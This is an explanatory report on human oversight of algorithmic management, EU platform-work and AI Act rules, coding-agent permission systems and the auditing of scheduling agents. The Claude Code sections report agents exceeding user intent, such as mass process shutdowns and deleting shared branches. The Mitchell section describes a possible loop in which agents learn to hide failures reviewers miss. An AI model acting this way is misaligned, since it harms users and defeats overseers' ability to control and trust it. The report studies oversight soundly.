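Much of the research on algorithmic management concerns its effects on workers' health and well-being. *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research for PEROSH, a network of European workplace safety institutes. The researchers screened more than 600 records and selected 33 peer-reviewed articles and 6 institutional reports with new evidence from 2022 to 2024.

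The review found that these systems often increased workload and time pressure while reducing workers' control over their work and their contact with colleagues. One of the reports, based on a survey of 27,250 workers across the EU, found that each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks, such as time pressure, and a 16.5% rise in health problems. Another, based on a survey of 5,141 workers in Nordic countries, found that stress was nearly twice as high where employers used algorithmic management intensively as where they did not use it.

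These are associations, and employers who already put workers under pressure may be more likely to buy such software. The studies also suggest that the harm depends on how employers use the software, since involving workers in decisions about it and explaining how it works seemed to reduce the harm.

The review was about health, so it provides little evidence on whether anyone could correct a bad assignment. Its findings are still relevant to that question, because workers with less discretion have less room to depart from an instruction that makes no sense, and workers who rarely speak to colleagues may not hear that a road is blocked or that last week's roster caused the same trouble.

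### Evidence on the ability to intervene

There is less evidence on whether workers and supervisors can change what the software decides. For platform workers, who get their jobs through an app, the obvious way to intervene is to refuse a job, but the software can penalise them for refusing. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries told researchers they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for riders who missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

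In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the tools thought their own decisions had improved, 27% reported that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. The same manager could have given all three answers, since a program can produce good rosters for reasons its user cannot follow. But that manager would find it hard to know when to override the program, because a mistake could look the same as a sensible choice.

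Managers also said the tools gave them more autonomy to make decisions, which is evidence against the idea that algorithmic management generally takes power away from managers. However, the survey covered mid-level managers, and a shift supervisor who receives a finished roster might answer differently. The survey also recorded opinions rather than how often managers tried and failed to change an assignment, which would be a more direct measure.

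Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Client advisers could formally override the result, but according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from intervening effectively. The algorithm classified job seekers and did not assign work to the advisers, but a supervisor with too many rosters to check could easily face the same problem.

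### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to use these tools. Managers who saw better decisions credited having more information, deciding faster and having more autonomy. Software can also treat workers more consistently than a supervisor who gives the best shifts to friends, but managers disagreed on whether it does. US managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think the tools had no effect on bias or increased it.

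Some workers prefer automated managers. US gig workers told Enriquez and Anttila about unstable schedules and emotional abuse from human managers in earlier low-wage jobs. They felt they had a little more control on a platform, at least if it had never deactivated their accounts. Giving supervisors more power to override could bring back the favouritism and bullying that these workers were glad to escape. Requiring supervisors to record a reason for each override would reduce this risk but not remove it.

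CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, argues that the problem is what employers set the software to optimise. A scheduler that minimises cost could also take account of minimum rest periods and the tasks workers want to learn. Some experimental evidence supports this view. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes an OECD experiment with workers at three German manufacturers, in which researchers varied a simulated management system. Consultation led to a design that participants thought would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

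BusinessEurope (2023), which represents employers, asked the European Commission to leave companies room to develop their own responsible approaches. It suggested a code of ethical principles that could change over time, and warned that regulatory uncertainty discourages firms from adopting AI. The EU, however, chose binding rules for platforms. Flexibility is useful for choosing what a scheduler should optimise, which differs between a hospital and a warehouse. The need for flexibility is a weaker argument against a basic right to have someone correct the result, because every employer's software will sometimes lack information that people on the spot have.

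### How the Platform Work Directive protects override

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers how platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo classify the people who work through them and how software manages those people. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms. The directive also gives unusually specific protection to the people who oversee the software.

Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override a decision. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing that job. This protection matters because an override often causes an immediate problem, such as a late delivery, while the harm it prevents may never appear in the records.

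At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If a platform finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, or that there is a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to prevent this, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This is probably the directive's strongest safeguard because nothing happens until a person acts. A platform that wanted to suspend a driver at 2 a.m. would need someone on duty then. By contrast, the software's ordinary assignments go ahead unless somebody stops them.

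EU data protection law already restricted fully automated decisions, but enforcement has been slow. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts, sometimes permanently, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator did not announce its fine of almost €825 million until August 2026. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

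Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of automated decisions and to a contact person with authority to discuss them. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. This could protect the income of a driver whose account the platform has wrongly closed. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

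The platform has two weeks to reply to a worker's request for review, which is too long to help with a delivery that takes 20 minutes. Under Article 11, the platform also has to correct a decision only if it infringed the worker's rights, and a badly planned route may infringe none. The correction is due within two weeks of the decision, so a worker who asks for a review ten days after the decision might get the reply after that deadline.

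Two other articles address some of the harms found in the health research. Article 12 requires platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and psychosocial risks, and bars them from using the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. Unlike the override rules, Article 12 protects only people with an employment relationship, so a courier wrongly classified as self-employed might not be covered. Article 20 requires platforms to let workers contact each other privately, which could restore some of the contact between colleagues that app-based work removes.

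### Which countries met the deadline

EU directives take effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the laws for this one. Two days after the deadline, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met it, citing a count by the news site EUobserver. Stawiska (2026) also reported, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that unions had warned that some other countries planned to weaken their existing labour laws.

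About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft, so it is too early to know whether protecting overseers from dismissal makes them more willing to override software.

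### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

The Platform Work Directive does not cover a supermarket or a hospital that schedules its own employees. The EU's AI Act might, because its list of high-risk systems includes AI used "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Article 14 requires the designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and override or interrupt it.

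Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use these systems. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers about the system before using it. Unlike the directive, these rules do not specifically protect overseers from dismissal.

The wording about individual behaviour and traits leaves a gap. A program that sent the fastest picker to the busiest aisle would probably count as high-risk. The shop scheduler in the example leaves the opening shift short of staff, but it might not count because it uses only sales figures. Adams-Prassl also points out that some management software may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

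The AI Act originally set these rules to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since delayed its high-risk requirements through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's proposal gave 2 December 2027 as the latest date for the category that includes workplace systems, so Article 14 will probably not apply to task-allocation software until then. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*.

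### Where the rules fall short

The table compares both sets of rules with the five conditions a person must meet to step in.

| Condition | What the rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Information about how the system works, and explanations of decisions under the directive | Whether overseers know about conditions on the ground, such as a blocked road |
| Reach | A way to override or interrupt the system under the AI Act | Whether anyone who can use it is on duty, or on site if necessary |
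| Authority | Power to override, with protection from punishment under the directive | Equivalent protection under the AI Act |
| Time | Enough staff, and a reply to review requests within two weeks, under the directive | How quickly someone must respond to a bad assignment |
| Practice | Competence and training | How often overseers must make such decisions themselves |

The rules secure authority best, presumably because a company can grant it in writing and an inspector can check the document. The other conditions can change from one hour to the next. For example, a food delivery platform might operate from 10 a.m. to midnight every day, or 98 hours a week. If its only overseer works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, that person is on duty for 35 of those hours. Intervention coverage could then be at most 36%, and would be zero every evening, when the platform is probably busiest. The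 requirement for enough staff might rule this out, but the directive does not specify how many people are enough or when they must be on duty.

The time available for each decision matters too. If the software proposed 200 suspensions a day and one person had to decide them all in an eight-hour shift, each would get less than two and a half minutes. A person would make every decision, as the directive requires, but would hardly have time to phone a driver and hear their side. National laws could deal with this by setting a response time for urgent problems, as California did for first responders' calls to robotaxi companies.

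A supervisor can change a roster from home, but physical access matters more when someone has to see or touch what has gone wrong. A supervisor looking at a screen might not be able to tell that a loading bay is blocked. The software could also send the only qualified supervisor to cover a staff shortage at another site. Neither law specifically forbids this, although a good safety assessment under Article 12 might identify the danger on a labour platform.

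Training alone does not keep supervisors in practice at drawing up rosters. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, offers some help in a checklist (EDPS, 2026). It advises organisations to reconsider their oversight arrangements whenever they update an automated system, because the update may make earlier training obsolete. It also suggests tracking how often people override the system.

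A low override rate could mean that the software is good or that supervisors have given up correcting it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) distinguishes checklists, which might cover whether a stop button exists, from tests of whether oversight works in a particular setting. An employer that uses scheduling software could occasionally have supervisors draw up a week's roster by hand before they see the software's version. This would keep the supervisors in practice, and any large difference between the two rosters would be worth discussing with the people who open the shop.

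## AI coding agents that decide when to ask for approval

Programmers who use an AI coding agent usually have the authority that the European rules try to secure for workplace supervisors. They can interrupt the agent while it edits files and runs commands. But it may take hundreds of actions in a day, more than anyone can study, so a permission system determines which ones wait for a person's approval.

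The most detailed public evidence is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 2026, Anthropic changed the default from asking users about individual actions to having software approve most of them. The company has a commercial interest in this change, since it reports that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. It has also published enough detail for outsiders to question some of its conclusions.

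### How a permission system sorts actions

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, which sorts actions into three groups. The agent can take actions in the first two without asking. The first covers reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and anything the user has specifically allowed in advance. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Everything else, including most commands and anything outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action.

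The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reconsiders only the actions it has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first step flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, but the full process blocked 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic's engineers removed so that a persuasive one could not sway the decision.

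When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The system automatically brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Harmless actions would rarely trigger this rule, because the classifier would block about four in 1,000. But the classifier could also block 19 dangerous actions in a session without triggering it, as long as no three blocks came in a row.

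Auto mode is a form of automated task allocation in which the task is deciding whether to approve an action. Anthropic wrote the rules, users and their employers can adjust them, and software applies them to each action. Manual approval spreads a person's attention over a long series of mostly harmless commands, while auto mode saves it for exceptions and finished work. But a user who gets a question after three blocked actions may not have been following the session. Like a remote worker helping a robotaxi, they would first have to work out what was going on.

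### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because reviewers pay less attention as approval requests accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue. Its engineers first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Like a low override rate, a high approval rate is ambiguous, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests they look more closely at plans than at commands. But a user might reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

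Users' settings are better evidence that they found the prompts a burden. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These users were still responsible for what the agent did, but had given up the chance to stop a command before it ran.

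Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but it does not easily explain why about five in six testers approved the command near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. Programmers would probably be more careful with a database their company depended on, so the study may underestimate how often they would catch a dangerous command.

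Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People who had to approve everything therefore added very little protection. They might add more if they reviewed only a few uncertain cases, but the experiment did not test this.

### Asking about fewer actions

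If reviewers get tired, a system that asks about fewer actions might catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this in a simulation with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe and the other 83 as needing approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using a language model for the less obvious ones, and escalated those that reached a threshold.

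The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Their chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

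| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions got through if the system escalated everything, and about 35 got through if it escalated 64% of all actions. With a capacity of 50 and everything escalated, 39% (about 32) still got through, so choosing a better threshold helped almost as much as doubling the reviewer's capacity.

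Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and acknowledges that the benefit of escalating less follows from that assumption. The idea of a tiring reviewer came from earlier work, including FALCON, the deferral algorithm that allows for fatigue. Turan also assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, which was not true of Anthropic's testers. If real reviewers resembled those testers, keeping them fresh would raise the number of dangerous commands they caught from about 5 in 100 to about 17, a worthwhile improvement that would still let most of the commands through.

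It is also hard to say which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the set of 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, and the three agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. An organisation needs to decide how much risk it will accept before it can tell whether its agents ask too often. Even then, better thresholds may not be enough. On Turan's difficult set, the software could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too.

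### The move to automatic approval

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, and in October the company announced a similar change for most of its Claude apps. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has such a mode, Auto-review, which passes approvals to a separate reviewer agent.

Anthropic's staff use auto mode, and the company has described some of the actions that auto mode stopped. In one long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer who had approved dozens of prompts that day might easily have let them through.

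The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the overall rate of harm would be about the same in both modes.

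The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them in Anthropic's earlier tests. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning copies of the code on their own computer, and the agent might start deleting the team's shared copies. Only the user knows which branches they meant, and they could probably clarify in a few seconds. A permission system could therefore make better use of people by asking them what they want, and use software to detect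 commands that are dangerous whatever the user intended.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The rise in interruptions suggests that automatic approval does not simply make people stop paying attention.

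Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This counts against the simple view that handing over approvals sidelines users, because the experienced users had handed them over and still intervened.

There are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked the tool or had trouble supervising it may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. Users also interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same reasons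 for interrupting, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of their turns.

The data also predate the change in default. Most users in the study would have begun by approving actions one at a time, which may have taught them what the agent tends to get wrong. Someone who starts in auto mode misses this experience, much like the later generations of plant operators in Bainbridge's paper. Anthropic could test whether this matters by comparing how people who started before and after August 2026 interrupt the agent, once both groups have used it for equally long.

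Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in every 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people would watch a screen closely for that long. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents in auto mode overnight, and they return finished code for review by morning. Nobody is likely to interrupt them during the night, so the morning review becomes the main point where a person can intervene.

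### Checking code that seems to work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewing finished code is also difficult. In its experiment, 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent initially produced one correct program, one with an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a "silent" defect that the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

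In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have produced a balance of zero. The researchers counted a defect as missed if it was still in the code the participant handed in.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The researchers used messages, test runs and other records to trace how far each participant got.

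| Stage | Number of silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the supplied tests | 65 |
| They checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| They produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. They did some extra checking in nearly every task, but it was often too general to help. For example, they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, they produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant.

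After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed a defect and 4.30 when they fixed it, so a manager could have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent much longer on tasks where they fixed it (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time may have gone on the repair itself. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful reviews, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

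Programming skill seemed to help people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so programming skill may matter more for this kind of review.

An obvious failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect is not established and needs further research.

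The study shows that people can check an agent's code, feel confident and still miss a serious error. No group wrote the programs unaided, so the study does not show that using an agent caused them to miss it. The tasks were short and artificial, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how many defects professional programmers miss in their own projects.

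### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that the problem gets worse with use and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

A person using a coding agent supervises it while trying to finish their own work, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their skills also fade, as Bainbridge predicted would happen to plant operators.

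Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, and many participants in the Python study relied on checks that could not have exposed the defect. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in other fields, programmers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. In the Python study, frequent users of agents did no worse than the others, as they might have if supervising agents quickly wore down people's ability to review code. But the study was too small to rule out such an effect, and frequent users may differ from the others in other ways.

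Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that training can create without anyone intending it. Developers often use people's ratings and approvals to judge and train AI systems. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it is confidently written and easy to skim. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident, oversimplified plans, which are harder to scrutinise. Overseers then approve even more readily, and the next round of training strengthens the pattern.

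According to Anthropic's figures, testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands late in a session, while Claude Code users approve 97% of all prompts. These are different groups, but if real users behaved like the tired testers, their approvals would barely distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to catch and hide the others. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure whether it is happening. A developer could weaken it by checking approvals against a separate measure of whether the action was right before training on them.

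Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works through a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This reply seems too pessimistic. In the Python study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks, but people may well adapt if they find out what they missed. In ordinary work, a silent defect might go unnoticed for months, so people would have much less opportunity to learn from it.

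Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records of the agent's work will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong and that people need attention and skill to assess them. Improving the agent's screen also would not give a programmer time to review its work properly. Besides having the agent ask users for their own judgment first, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it present related changes together for one review. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, remove targets that reward quick approval and test reviewers with planted errors.

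The third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on tired people's preferences could reward agents for weakening those people's judgment. Unlike this objection, auto mode keeps the oversight but gives most of it to another AI system, a classifier. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports doing this for clearly dangerous commands. But someone still has to judge whether the classifier is working, and that person will see fewer of the agent's actions than users did when they approved each one.

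### What a count of human involvement leaves out

Companies sometimes describe oversight by how often people take part. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. This suggests its agents were not developing software largely on their own.

The figure does not measure how well those people understood the changes. Someone who redesigned the code would count as involved, but someone who typed one sentence of instructions and accepted the result might count too. By a similar measure, a person was involved in all 43 Python tasks in which participants missed the silent defect.

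An overall percentage can also hide which tasks lack human involvement. Anthropic analysed individual actions by agents its customers had built and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If the same pattern held at Google DeepMind, the roughly 12% of changes made without human help could include some of the hardest to understand. Google could find out more by asking the people involved in a random sample of changes to explain what the code does, what could go wrong and how they would reverse the change.

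## How to audit an AI agent that assigns work to people

When an AI agent draws up a roster or dispatches a technician, it can move someone away from an intervention point or back to one, so an organisation needs to check how the agent's assignments affect people's ability to step in. Nobody seems to have published an audit of an agent for this effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

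An auditor can still assemble a procedure from staffing assessments, safety drills and experiments on bias in hiring. These methods have track records on their own, but the combination is untried. Many of the checks on reviewers come from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department. That report is mainly about agents that interact with one another, but it also covers "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more activity than people can check.

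### What an auditor can inspect

*Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, a November 2026 post by Sze and Zhang on a Microsoft developer blog, describes how they built an agent that schedules training for sports teams. The agent does not roster workers, but it has the features an auditor would examine in one that does: an objective, fixed rules, logs and a point for human review.

A language model interprets preferences, such as keeping Fridays fairly light, and proposes times. Ordinary code checks the rules that have a definite answer. In one example, a Muay Thai programme needs four hours, split into two sessions at least two days apart that don't clash with other teams' sessions. The system saves traces of the agent's work and checkpoints from each run.

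This division of work suits intervention points because code can enforce a rule that a qualified operator must stay within reach of the plant, whereas a model might trade that rule off against other preferences. But code checks only the rules that somebody has written, so a roster that sends the only qualified person away could still pass every check.

Human review in this system is optional and lets a person add guidance before scheduling starts. For a staff roster, an auditor would also want to know who approves the finished version and whether that person can see the gaps in it.

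Part of an agent's objective may be set outside its instructions. Microsoft also offers an agent that reschedules field technicians, and the dispatcher chooses which outstanding jobs to give it. If the dispatcher selects a list of urgent jobs, the agent schedules those early. If the list is empty, it only rearranges existing bookings, for instance to reduce travel. Staying near a control panel is unlikely to be on any list of jobs, so nothing would make the agent keep someone there. An auditor therefore needs the lists and settings for each run as well as the agent's instructions.

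According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, an agent that schedules customer service shifts logs every action, including manual overrides. Even a log this complete would probably not record that a supervisor wanted to change a shift but gave up. It would also show where the agent sent people, which may differ from where they went, so the auditor can compare the log with door, login and vehicle records.

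### Listing the intervention points

The auditor begins with the process that people are responsible for. For each serious failure, the list should state what a person would do to stop it, where, with whose permission, and how long they would have. The person can act in time only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control + time to act < time available

In a hypothetical water treatment plant, a chemical pump can stick open, and operators have 20 minutes to stop it before overdosed water leaves the site. An operator in the building needs 3 minutes to notice the problem, 6 to work out the cause, 2 to reach the pump and 1 to shut it off, for a total of 12. If the operator is at a pumping station 50 minutes away, the total is 60.

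Some entries will turn out not to be intervention points. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the person is only being notified. An auditor could detect this from the timestamps in the log.

The scheduling agent needs its own entry because a supervisor can correct a bad roster only after the agent publishes it and before the shift starts. If the agent publishes the roster at 6 p.m. for a shift that starts at 7 p.m., the supervisor has an hour to find the problem and get someone to fill the gap.

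### Recording who could step in, hour by hour

Suppose the water plant runs two 12-hour shifts a day. Several qualified operators work the day shift, and one works the night shift with a technician who is not allowed to stop the chemical pump. Before the company installs a scheduling agent, a qualified operator is always in the building, so intervention coverage is 168 hours a week.

The agent also schedules maintenance at the distant pumping station. Because the night operator has few routine jobs, the agent sends whoever is on duty that night to the station, for 10 hours on four nights a week and 7 hours on a fifth. The only qualified person is therefore away for 47 hours a week.

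| Weekly measure | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts filled | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| People on duty each night | 2 | 2 |
| Hours with a qualified operator on duty | 168 | 168 |
| Hours with someone able to step in | 168 | 121 |

Coverage has fallen to 72%, although every measure based on headcount is unchanged. At night it is only 44% (37 of 84 hours). If a pump is equally likely to stick at any time, there is a 28% chance that nobody can stop it when it does. If it is twice as likely to stick in an hour of the night as in an hour of the day, the chance is 37%.

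To find the gap, the auditor records whether each person on duty meets each condition. At 2 a.m. on one of these nights, the record would look like this:

| Condition | Operator at the pumping station | Technician at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the state of the plant | No | Yes |
| Can reach the control | No | Yes |
| Has authority | Yes | No |
| Has enough time | No | Yes |
| Has recent practice | Yes | No |

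At least one of the two people meets each condition, but neither meets them all. A secure remote login might solve the problem if it showed the operator the plant's readings and worked reliably from the pumping station.

An auditor can establish authority and reach fairly easily from permission lists and location records. To assess practice, the auditor needs the date when each person last did the task unaided, since a certificate may be years old. Knowledge is the hardest to record. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of completed work, including what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. An auditor could ask operators similar questions about the past hour.

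The intervals between records must be short enough to catch any absence longer than the process allows. If a plant allows an operator to be away for only 20 minutes, an hourly record could miss a 30-minute absence.

### Comparing coverage before and after

The company can look for gaps in coverage before it relies on the agent. It could give the agent last month's jobs and staff records, have it draw up rosters that nobody follows, and calculate the coverage they would have produced. This would be much cheaper than NuScale's simulator test of its smaller crew, but it would not show how people behave under the new rosters.

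Comparing coverage after the agent starts work with coverage the month before could mislead, because holidays and illness also affect coverage. A similar plant without the agent would help the auditor separate these effects. If coverage there fell by 5 hours over the same period, the agent would probably account for about 42 of the 47 hours lost at the first plant. In this example, the auditor could also trace the absences directly to the agent's assignments. Declines in knowledge or practice are harder to trace, so a comparison site is more useful for them.

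Even if the first result is good, the company should repeat the comparison at regular intervals and whenever it changes the model, the rules or the sites the agent covers. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) warns that a workflow can meet every condition when an organisation introduces it but fail later, because the people who will eventually oversee it never get the experience they need.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends regular periods in which people do delegated work without AI. Rosters that supervisors draw up by hand during these periods would also give the auditor a new baseline.

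### Unannounced drills

Coverage is an estimate of whether people could step in, and the auditor can test it with a drill. The auditor triggers a simulated alarm and measures how long someone takes to carry out the correct response. The drill stops just before the step that would shut down the real process. The duty manager should know about the drill so that nobody calls the emergency services, and someone must be ready to end it if a real problem occurs.

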